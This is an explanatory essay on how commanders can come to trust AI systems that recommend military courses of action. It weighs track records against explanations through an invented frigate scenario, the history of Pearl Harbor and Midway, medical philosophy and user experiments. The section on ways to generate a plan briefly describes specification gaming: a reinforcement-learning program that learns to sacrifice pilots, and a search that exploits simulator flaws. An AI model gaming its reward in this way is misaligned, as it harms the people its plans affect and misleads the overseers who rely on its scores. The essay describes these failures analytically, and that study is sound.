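# Earning Trust in AI That Recommends Military Courses of Action

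## What course-of-action recommenders do and what it means to trust one

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for a military mission. It states which forces do what, where, when and in what order. A planning staff normally draws up several, tests them and presents them to a commander, who picks one. A COA recommender is software that does part of the staff's work by generating, comparing or ranking plans, while the commander still decides.

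Early course-of-action recommenders applied military doctrine that experts had written as explicit rules. Newer ones learn from data or use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Armed forces disclose little about these newer systems, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, so outsiders can hardly tell how mature they are. Some related uses are public. Park and colleagues mention the Maven Smart System, a US military intelligence platform in which Anthropic's language model Claude has helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. Ranking targets is a narrower task than proposing a whole plan, and the US Air Force has tried using software for the latter in planning experiments.

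### How a staff arrives at a plan

The US Navy plans in six steps, as listed by Tactical Training Group Pacific, one of its training commands: mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis (wargaming), COA comparison and decision, writing plans and orders, and transition. A recommender applies mainly to the first four.

In mission analysis, the staff works out what higher headquarters wants, what forces are available and what is still unknown. Planners fill the gaps with assumptions. The *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), a handbook from the US Naval War College's College of Maritime Operational Warfare, allows only assumptions that planners need to continue planning, and they must not assume away an enemy capability. An assumption that nobody confirms or disproves counts as a risk. The exception is that subordinate staffs treat higher headquarters' assumptions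 as facts. If someone enters one of these assumptions into a recommender as a fact, the output may not show that it was a guess.

The staff then develops courses of action. Planners first put generic forces on a map, to avoid settling too early on particular ships or squadrons, and assign real units and timings later. Each plan must be suitable (it accomplishes the mission as the commander has defined it), feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in cost, risk and law, distinguishable from the other plans, and complete. A plan is viable if evaluators judge it feasible and tactically valid, though a viable plan can still fail.

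The staff then wargames each plan, playing it forward against the enemy's likely moves. A group of officers called the red cell acts as a thinking opponent. According to the College of Maritime Operational Warfare, its job is to expose weaknesses in the plan, not to win. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, which follows much the same sequence, rates wargaming as the most reliable way to understand and improve a plan short of carrying it out. Finally, the staff compares the surviving plans with one another and against criteria set beforehand, and the commander decides.

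Software can enter at any of these points. It can read orders and intelligence during mission analysis, propose plans, play them against a simulated enemy, or score them for comparison. The point of entry determines what the humans still see. A staff that writes three plans and asks software to score them knows what it put in, but if the software writes the three plans, the staff never sees the ones it discarded. In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) warn that an algorithm can determine what people get to consider without revealing what it left out. They therefore regard the usual distinction between supporting a decision and making one as more comforting than real.

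Errors in one step also carry over into later ones. Park and colleagues observe that if the staff misjudges the enemy's likely courses of action, the plans based on that judgement may fail even if they are well made.

### A disabled warship and three plans

Take an invented case. A missile has wrecked the engines of a frigate, which now lies motionless 25 minutes' flight from the nearest friendly airfield. A tug will arrive in 30 hours. Until then the staff has six fighters with which to protect the ship, too few to guard every approach all the time. The enemy has strike aircraft to the north and missile boats among islands to the east. From these facts the recommender produces three plans, in this order:

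| Rank and plan | What the six fighters do | Where the plan is weak | Simulated chance that the ship survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Wait on the runway and take off together when an allied radar aircraft reports a raid | Needs about 35 minutes' warning | 81% |
| 2. Overhead | Keep two aircraft above the ship day and night | Two aircraft cannot stop a large raid | 74% |
| 3. Forward | Patrol to the north and intercept strike aircraft before they can fire | Leaves the eastern side almost open | 69% |

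All three courses of action are viable. Whether Alert should rank first depends on factors that aren't in the table, above all whether the radar aircraft can give 35 minutes' warning at night and in bad weather. The commander sees a ranking and three percentages, and has perhaps an hour to decide.

### Three ways to generate a plan

The same table could come from quite different software, and what might be wrong with it depends on which.

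A recommender can work by searching over a simulation. Engineers first specify what the software may vary (which aircraft fly, where and when), the limits it must respect (fuel, crew rest, the number of aircraft) and what it should maximise, here the ship's chance of survival. The software proposes a plan, runs it through a simulated battle many times with chance events varying each time, records the score, alters the plan and tries again. It keeps the plans with the best scores.

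The typical error is to recommend a plan that works better in the simulation than it would at sea. This is partly due to chance. Suppose that all three plans would actually save the ship 70 times in 100, and that the software simulates each of them 100 times. The results will vary by several points through luck, and the top plan will on average show about 74 percent. If the software tries a thousand equally good plans, the top one will show well over 80. Running each plan more times shrinks that error, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the simulation itself, such as a radar aircraft that always gives 40 minutes' warning. A search will tend to find such a flaw, because plans that rely on it score well.

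In reinforcement learning, the software learns a way of choosing actions instead of searching for a new plan each time. Balis and O'Neill describe the method as trial and error with reward and punishment. In each simulated battle, the program takes in the situation as input, picks an action, such as launching two fighters, and receives a number as its reward. Over many battles, an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. After training, the program can produce a plan for a new situation, in the form of a sequence of actions, within moments.

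These programs commonly go wrong in two ways. First, their designers may reward the wrong behaviour. If they reward the program for a ship still afloat at hour 30 but don't penalise it for lost pilots, it will learn to sacrifice pilots. Second, the program may face conditions it wasn't trained for. Real battles are rare and yield little data, as Balis and O'Neill note, so the program learns mostly from simulated ones, and its skill may not extend beyond them. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrate the problem with the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but coped badly with people who jaywalked or pushed a bicycle. Their judgement that learning systems were largely unready for operations applies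 to 2021, but conditions in use still differ from those in training, and an enemy has every reason to increase the difference.

**Language-model agents.** A language-model agent works in a loop. It chooses a step, calls another program to carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next step. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) outline a concept, not a built system, for using such agents in the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent splits the commander's request into parts and hands them to specialised agents, each of which may use only certain databases and tools. One might fetch the weather, another the state of the aircraft, and a third the intelligence reports. The coordinating agent then assembles their answers into options with the evidence attached. A human must approve anything that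 affects operations or weapons before it takes effect.

An agent's characteristic error is a small early mistake that carries through the later steps. Braga and colleagues cite evidence that agents do worse as tasks lengthen, because they plan badly, lose track of earlier information and compound their errors. If a plan takes 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about two in three. In the frigate case, an agent might read last week's maintenance table and count six serviceable fighters when there are five. The rotation, fuel and timings would then be consistent with one another but wrong, and the prose would read as smoothly as if they were right.

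An agent may well call a search program as one of its tools, in which case the staff has to worry about both the simulation and the maintenance table.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an opinion about something, a willingness to depend on it, or the act of depending on it. Trust researchers distinguish these three meanings, and anyone judging a recommender needs to do the same.

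The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Trust matters only when that person has something to lose. They distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. A person takes the risk only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. A commander might therefore accept the software's plan for a supply run and refuse its plan for the frigate without changing their opinion of the software.

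In their account, people are worth trusting if they have ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (holding to acceptable principles). Ability is specific to a domain, so a question about whether you trust someone must also specify what you trust them to do. They also deny that predictability is enough, because a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, yet nobody trusts that superior with bad news.

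Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom others perceive as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop, they say, takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Software is harder to classify than a colleague or the weather. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of trust in machines, drops the requirement and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The three qualities of the trusted person become three kinds of information about the machine: performance (what it does and how well it has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the case at hand) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A recommender built to protect moving convoys may have a fine record and sound algorithms and still be unsuitable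 for decisions about a ship that cannot move.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, while Lee and See define it as an attitude. Willingness is what matters for a commander, so trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the system when being wrong would do harm. Trustworthiness is how far the system actually deserves such dependence for a stated task. Mayer and colleagues modelled trustworthiness as the trusting person perceives it, but it is dangerous when that perception differs from the system's actual trustworthiness.

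Reliance is what people do with advice, whether they follow it, check it or ignore it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See point to operators who trust a machine but leave it off because they have no time to set it up. Conversely, a commander with ten minutes left and no other plan may follow the software while trusting it very little. Counting how often officers accept the software's advice therefore measures reliance, but can't establish how much they trust it or whether the advice was good.

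Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little trust distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

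Knowing how often the recommender is right on average is not enough. Suppose that it gives good advice 95% of the time against air raids and 55% of the time against missile boats, and that it handles equal numbers of each. An officer who believes it is right 75% of the time has the correct average, but will trust it too little against air raids and too much against missile boats. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for trust that follows such differences between functions and between situations. The frigate's commander needs this kind of trust because the decision concerns one plan on one night.

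### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust from thick trust in their undated slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust means knowing what something will do. It rests on predictable and reliable behaviour, and it holds only in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why someone will act. Because it draws on an understanding of their aims and reasons, it extends to situations nobody has faced before. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover everything that happens in battle.

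Roff and Danks apply this distinction to weapons that can build plans and that choose and attack targets on their own. Such weapons fit neither side of it, because they adapt, which makes them hard for soldiers to predict, and they have no human beliefs or desires for soldiers to understand. The result is a paradox in which more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. Roff and Danks suggest remedies that include specialist handlers, like those who work with military dogs, and joint training with the whole unit.

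A recommender is an easier case in one respect, because a commander can read the plan before anyone acts on it. The distinction still applies, with some adjustment. Thin trust in a recommender requires advice of predictable quality, meaning a known rate of good plans in known conditions. It doesn't require predicting which plan the software will rank first, since a staff that could do that would have little need for the software. Thin trust therefore depends on whether tonight's conditions are among the known ones, and a motionless frigate with six fighters may well not be.

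Thick trust is harder to establish, and the difficulty depends on the type of software. A search program has a written goal that an officer can read and dispute. A program trained by reinforcement learning has a written reward, but what it learned from that reward may differ from what its designers meant. A language-model agent has instructions and training, but neither provides a formula for what it will prefer. Balis and O'Neill avoid this difficulty by defining trust in AI as positive expectations about its behaviour, without assuming a motive. A staff can work with that definition, but it leaves out what Roff and Danks believe allows trust to extend to new situations, which is an understanding of the system's motives.

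### Whose trust

Balis and O'Neill hold that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article on the politics of trust in military robotics and AI, adds that allies must trust one another's systems.

These people have different things at risk and see different evidence. The operator works with the recommender daily, knows its quirks and can often catch a wrong aircraft count. The commander may see only the ranking, but answers for the lives of the pilots and the frigate's crew. A minister has to trust the organisation that tested the software and trained the people who work with it, and does not judge plan Alert at all. Balis and O'Neill think this institutional level is the hardest to get right and arguably the most critical. The public mostly learns of such a system when something has gone wrong,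 and is less forgiving of machines than of people.

Trust at one level may not carry over to the next. Konaev and colleagues report a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people did, and 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted it, compared with 25 percent in the United States. If people trust AI less as they age, rather than because of the generation they belong to, the juniors who run a recommender will continue to trust it more than the seniors who must act on it. Neither group's trust is evidence of how well the software works. In a coalition, one commander may commit aircraft on a recommendation that an ally's commander refuses to act on.

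The commander's position is the most exposed because the commander turns advice into orders. When the software recommends plan Alert, the frigate's commander can ask why the software ranks it first, or how often its first choices have worked in similar conditions. Bruce Nagy argued in a 2022 paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium that such a system earns trust through performance. The commander has to decide before the fighters' first shift begins. What should persuade someone in that position to commit forces on the software's advice?

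## Why a good explanation does not by itself earn trust

In *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, Nagy (2022) argues that commanders will act on advice that is unwelcome or demands sacrifice only if its source has been right before. A good explanation won't be enough. Nagy works on recommenders of this kind as a research engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, so he is concerned with getting them accepted as well as making them good.

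### Nagy's argument

Nagy's argument starts from the premise that war brings events nobody planned for, including failures of one's own equipment. He draws on *Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts*, Mark Cancian's study for the Washington think tank CSIS. Software handles such events badly, and Nagy notes that battle decision aids have failed catastrophically when their inputs fell outside the expected range. To help with surprises, a recommender must sometimes recommend committing forces against a threat its users think unlikely.

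Nagy then turns to the Japanese attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. By his account, a lot of data pointed to an attack, and someone had reviewed it and concluded that an attack was likely, but nobody believed this conclusion enough to commit forces. He treats that reviewer as the human equivalent of explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output.

Nagy imagines a recommender in the reviewer's place. It might have supported its warning with data from wargames it had taken part in about surprise attacks on the base, cited statistical likelihoods and patterns in Japanese movements, or shown how to respond faster. He doubts that the leadership would have listened in any of these cases. He thinks even a perfect recommender would have left the outcome much the same unless it had already impressed the same officers with reliable advice in wargames and tests.

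His second case is the Japanese defeat at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese believed they had better forces and the advantage of surprise. They did not allow for American codebreakers, for aviators who carried out nearly suicidal attacks, or for how hastily their own crews would rearm and refuel aircraft. Nagy asks whether they would have believed software that uncovered these weaknesses. Overconfidence makes unwelcome advice harder to accept, and he suggests trust may be the only human factor that can overcome it.

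Nagy's own design gives causal and statistical reasons for each plan, but he holds that explanations are not enough when the advice calls for a large change. He proposes a nine-stage process for building a record before anyone deploys the system.

The argument combines a claim about what commanders will do with one about what they ought to do. The Pearl Harbor example could at best support the first claim. Even if officers ignored a sound explanation in 1941, that doesn't show they were right to want a track record instead.

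### Pearl Harbor according to historians

No AI took part in these events, and nobody can test whether a trusted adviser would have changed what happened in December 1941. The case can therefore only illustrate Nagy's thesis, and how well it does so depends on the history.

He gets two details wrong, though neither affects the argument. He places the 3rd Fleet at Pearl Harbor, but the fleet there was the Pacific Fleet under Admiral Husband Kimmel. He also dates Japan's attack on the Russians at Port Arthur to about half a decade earlier, but it took place in 1904. It matters more whether anyone had an explanation for the commanders to disbelieve.

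There were warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. An air attack on the base had been a standard scenario in US fleet exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and in August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid. A Hoover Institution essay cites a March 1941 report that foresaw a surprise attack on Oahu, where the base is. Early that year the US ambassador in Tokyo had passed on a rumour of a plan for such an attack.

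The Americans did not have the plan itself. They could read Japan's diplomatic code, but the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that the Japanese navy used different codes and changed them several times in the months before the attack. The strike force also kept radio silence, and HistoryNet points out that codebreakers cannot learn what an enemy never transmits. Days before the force arrived, naval analysts under Commander Joseph Rochefort told Kimmel that they did not know where four Japanese carriers were. Parker, in the series *United States Cryptologic History*, examined Japanese navy messages from the months before the attack that pointed to the creation of a massive carrier strike force, but these were not translated until 1945.

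The classic account is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She describes how signs of the attack lay scattered among government agencies, and nobody at the centre had put them together. Some got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them.

Nagy describes an analyst who assembled the evidence and commanders who refused to believe the result, whereas in Wohlstetter's account nobody assembled the evidence, so there was no full explanation to refuse. A trusted recommender would have helped only if someone had first given it that evidence. The passage Nagy quotes from Cancian fits Wohlstetter's account at least as well as Nagy's. It lists restricted access, gaps, delays, confusion about meaning and preconceptions about where an attack might come, and only the preconceptions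 resemble a lack of trust.

American commanders believed the warning they received before Pearl Harbor and moved forces because of it. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, and in the following days US carriers set out with aircraft to reinforce Wake and Midway. A War on the Rocks article drawn from Cancian's study says the Americans expected a war but were surprised by where it began.

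Wohlstetter's evidence still leaves room for part of Nagy's argument. The foreword to her book attributes the surprise at Pearl Harbor to "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar dangers instead of likely ones. An adviser who had often been right might plausibly have persuaded Kimmel to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, but the events at Pearl Harbor are not evidence that one would have.

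### One analyst, believed and disbelieved

The following six months make a better test, because the analyst stayed the same while his standing changed. In March 1942 Rochefort warned his superiors of a coming Japanese operation. He had not fully broken the code and could not be sure, so they replied that they saw no sign of an attack. Two Japanese aircraft then flew over Honolulu at night and dropped bombs, which did no damage. The political scientist Erik Dahl tells this story in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure*.

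By late May, Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, was ready to risk his carriers on Rochefort's forecast that the Japanese would attack Midway. Becker (2017), in *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence, Decisive Action*, writes that Nimitz fully trusted his intelligence team because it had correctly predicted Japanese actions at the Battle of the Coral Sea, a month before Midway. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) recounts that the team had also begun to issue daily assessments that spring. These gave the fleet's staff smaller forecasts to compare with events. Nimitz's trust in the team is better evidence for Nagy's thesis than either of the cases Nagy chose.

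But other things had also changed. Rochefort's team could now read messages in the main Japanese naval code, though only 10 to 15 percent of them. Its forecast also depended on the analysts' belief that "AF", the target named in the Japanese messages, was Midway, and others could test that belief. The analysts had Midway announce that its water-distilling plant was failing, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Nimitz then pressed his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, for specifics, and Layton gave him a bearing, a distance and an hour.

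Wrongly ignoring the forecast would also have been much worse than wrongly acting on it. Safford (2020) records the reasoning in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*. If the fleet prepared and no attack came, the commanders would look silly, but the ships would have time to refuel and return to station. An attack on an unprepared fleet would be a second Pearl Harbor. A commander can sensibly act on such a forecast without much confidence in it.

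Dahl's explanation in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) combines these elements. He concludes that commanders were unreceptive to warnings before Pearl Harbor and receptive before Midway, and he argues that even excellent analysis won't convince a decision-maker without solid evidence. Jamie Sculerati, a retired US Air Force colonel who reviewed the book, comes closer to Nagy, remarking that commanders who trust a source may accept incomplete or ambiguous information from it. Midway supports at most a weaker version of Nagy's claim. Rochefort's good record got his superiors to listen, and evidence they could check helped them reach a decision.

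### What the Japanese could have learned

Nagy also overstates Japan's advantage. His claim that a wargame would have given Japan nearly a 100 percent chance of winning is a guess. In *H-006-1* (2017), the U.S. Navy's historian Samuel Cox counts four Japanese carriers with 248 aircraft at the decisive point, against three American carriers with 233 and another 127 aircraft on Midway itself. Japan had sent a far larger fleet to sea, but most of it was too far away to affect the battle.

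The Japanese did hold a wargame. Cox reports that the officer playing the Americans did what Nimitz later did, with similar results, and that the umpire ruled his actions impossible. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) is more sceptical. In the familiar version, dice gave American bombers from Midway nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, and Rear Admiral Ugaki cut the number to three. The only witness to describe this was the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, and historians have shown several of his other recollections to be false.

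Even if the story is true, Ugaki had a reason. High-altitude bombers could rarely hit a manoeuvring ship, and in the real battle they dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships and all missed. Dive-bombers did the damage. So the game may have produced roughly the right result for the wrong reason. An officer who examined its reasoning would have rejected a forecast that came true. If he had judged the game only by the outcome, though, he would have kept trusting it despite how badly it overrated high-altitude bombing.

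Another problem with Nagy's remedy for overconfidence is that success can itself make people overconfident. Japan's commanders were overconfident because they had been winning for months. Nagy also traces Armenia's confidence before its 2020 defeat by Azerbaijan to its victory in the previous war, though he labels this interpretation conjecture. In both cases, people relied on a good record after conditions had changed. A recommender's users could make the same mistake, especially after a long run of successes.

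### The case for judging by results

Philosophers have argued about what people ought to rely on, which Nagy's history cannot settle, and much of their argument comes from medicine. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They use both because patients demonstrably benefit. Many other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, it is a mistake to give up accuracy for explanations, and that people should instead carefully validate an opaque system for the specific task they want it to do.

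Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, base this view on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a ship on the horizon without knowing any optics. By the same standard, they argue, a doctor may believe an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable, such as formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes in the input upset the output, expert knowledge, and a record of successful and unsuccessful use. They also argue that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem, because one then needs grounds for trusting whatever makes it transparent.

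In their view, an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but the doctor must still deliberate about whether to do what it recommends. The same applies to the frigate's commander, who might be justified in believing that plan Alert gives the ship the best chance of survival and still prefer plan Overhead because it puts fewer pilots at risk.

Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues (2021) allow for both routes in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. People have intrinsic trust when they can follow a system's reasoning and it matches their idea of good reasoning. They have extrinsic trust when they rely on evaluations of its behaviour, such as test results or the judgement of an expert who has examined it. Either can be warranted, but only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that people would trust a worse system less. The extrinsic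 trust Nagy wants must meet this condition. Nagy offers the hours of paperwork a recommender saves in wargames as a reason for officers to take part. If officers come to trust it because it saves them that time, their trust would survive a decline in its advice and so would not be warranted.

The medical comparison has limits. Doctors learned that lithium works by repeatedly comparing treated patients with untreated ones. A staff cannot defend the same frigate a hundred times with the software's plan and a hundred times without it, and the enemy, unlike a patient's body, will adapt to defeat the plan. A commander can therefore use reliabilism to identify what kind of evidence is needed, but that evidence may be impossible to collect.

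### The case for insisting on reasons

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that we don't have to choose between accurate models and understandable ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the first completely, because if it did, it could replace it. If it matches 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats her example of a program that had to identify a picture of a dog. One heatmap marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another, marking the evidence for a transverse flute, looked almost the same.

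Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to read. American courts have used a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. She shows that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well. She argues that simple models often match opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, and that people making high-stakes decisions should then use the simple one. They can see what it takes into account and catch a typing error in the input before someone is denied parole because of it.

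A military staff can follow this advice only in part. It can insist on readable rules for scoring plans, but no one has a short list of rules for producing a good plan to defend a frigate. But unlike a judge with a risk score, officers can check the fuel, timings and assumptions in the plan itself, whatever produced it.

A more basic objection is that Nagy's premise undermines his conclusion. If war is certain to bring surprises, some of the most important decisions will fall outside any record. Nagy concedes that nobody can predict how a model will behave on inputs outside its limits, and that it therefore cannot be trusted there. He proposes planning for effects instead of causes. Without foreseeing a suicide bomber or a new missile, the software can test a plan against the loss of the runway, whatever the cause, and prepare an alternative. With no runway, plan Alert fails, while plan Overhead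 at least has two aircraft already in the air. This is good planning practice, but because no record covers the case, a commander who uses it is relying on reasons for thinking the plan will work.

Commanders may also have to justify their decisions in law. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must not attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians. Courts judge such decisions by what the commander could reasonably have known. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, that of needlessly devastating northern Norway during his retreat. The judges accepted that the facts as he saw them could justify his belief that the devastation was militarily necessary, even though he was wrong. A commander who argues only that the software is usually right has not addressed the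 facts of the particular attack. The software's track record would still matter in such a trial, because relying on software whose error rate nobody had measured is hard to call reasonable.

Some developers of military AI think that explanation is needed for trust as well as for law. Jeff Druce, a scientist at the US company Charles River Analytics, says in an interview reported in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) that users cannot see the reasoning behind a machine-made course of action and need a way to examine it in order to trust it. He has a commercial interest because he builds software that provides explanations, but he reports user studies that support his view. He also mentions a move that no expert understood, which helped a DeepMind program beat a human master at the board game Go. He says a comparable move in war might be extremely effective but hard to trust.

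The Go example can support either side of the argument. People accept the strange move today because the program won, and they have since seen such programs win many games. Go has fixed rules and can be replayed without harm, so a program can build a record that makes its reasons almost irrelevant. A commander facing an equally strange plan has no such record to rely on and can lose the ship by trying the plan.

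### Wood's middle position

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that explainable AI is useful to the armed forces but that they overrate it. In his view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system and the people who investigate its failures, and do much less for those who use it in combat.

Explanations are hard to get right, because a short one may omit the factor that the system has misjudged, and a full one may take more time and technical knowledge than a soldier has. Wood also worries that explanations may lead commanders to assume that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself, and officials to treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. Wood considers close teamwork between a system and a person who knows it well most important, and either attitude would undermine it.

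Like Roff and Danks, Wood uses military dogs and their handlers as a model. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but its handler can tell when it will and won't behave. Wood says he can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, but that describing them to a stranger would not help much. One is faster and more frantic, for example, but the stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with.

Wood's main historical case is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence and to poor cooperation between the crew, their equipment and other units, not to opacity in the ship's Aegis combat system. That is fair as far as the algorithms go. However, some of the crew thought the airliner was descending towards them when the ship's own data showed it climbing, and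 the display did not make the trend obvious. A screen that drew attention to the climb would have helped, and under a broad definition it would have been an explanation.

Wood writes mainly about autonomous weapons, and some of his points apply to recommenders more than others. Lack of time is less of a problem for a planning staff, which may have an hour or a day where a missile crew has seconds. His warning about treating explanations as a formality applies in full, since a recommender that writes fluent reasons will impress an official more easily than one that prints three percentages. The handler's familiarity is valuable, but it amounts to an undocumented track record in one person's head. Nobody else can audit it, and it is lost when that person leaves.

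### What each is for

A commander who wants to know how often an AI's advice is good needs a record of how its past advice turned out. An explanation gives the reasons for one plan, and even if those reasons are excellent, the commander cannot tell from them how many other plans had equally convincing reasons and failed.

A record of past results is of little use for finding a fault. If a language-model agent has miscounted the serviceable fighters, a maintenance officer who sees the count among the reasons can quickly correct it. Someone who saw only the results would notice a problem only after several plans had failed, and would still not know the cause. Investigators also need the reasons, along with the inputs, to tell whether the supplier, the staff or the commander made the mistake. For these purposes, the explanation has to describe what the software actually did. A plausible story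 composed afterwards could hide the fault or lead investigators to blame the wrong person.

A commander facing a new case needs both the explanation and the track record. Suppose the recommender was tested in 200 wargames resembling the frigate's situation, and its top plan saved the ship in 160 of them (80 percent). The explanation for plan Alert shows that it depends on warning from the radar aircraft, so an analyst sorts the games by whether that aircraft was available. The top plan worked in 141 of the 150 games with the aircraft (94 percent) and in 19 of the 50 without it (38 percent). If a storm has grounded the radar aircraft tonight, the commander should go by the 38 percent, which the analyst could not have found from the explanation or the overall record alone. If none of the 200 games included a storm, the record has no success rate for those conditions, and the commander has only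 the explanation to go on.

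## What experiments show about explanations and reliance

An explanation helps a commander if it makes good advice easier to tell from bad. Suppose a recommender produces 100 plans, of which 90 are good, and the staff checks the explanation of each one. If checking leads the staff to reject half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones, it accepts 81 good plans and 5 bad ones, so about 94 percent of the accepted plans are good. If the staff instead rejects a tenth of each, it accepts 81 good plans and 9 bad ones, so the figure is still 90 percent and the time spent checking was wasted.

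Before anyone checks, the odds that a plan is good are 9 to 1. For plans that the staff accepts after checking, these odds are multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of good plans accepted and b is the share of bad ones accepted. If the staff accepts 90 percent of good plans and 50 percent of bad ones, a/b is 1.8 and the odds rise to 16.2 to 1. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept plans raises both a and b. If it raised acceptance from 80 to 95 percent for both good and bad plans, the odds would not change, but on average 9.5 of every 10 bad plans would go ahead instead of 8.

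Catching bad plans also means rejecting some good ones. If 10 of 100 plans are bad, a staff that rejects half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones throws out 5 bad plans and 9 good ones. That makes sense only if following a bad plan does much more harm than dropping a good one. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Asking people whether they like an explanation, or whether it makes them trust the system more, measures neither rate.

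### Experiments before language models

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51 percent alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 percent. When the AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them notice its errors.

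Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that its answer was right. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

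On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, the AI scored 84 percent, and people who saw its answers and confidence scores reached 89 percent. Adding explanations didn't improve on this, and they didn't significantly beat the confidence score on any task. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned to doubt the AI.

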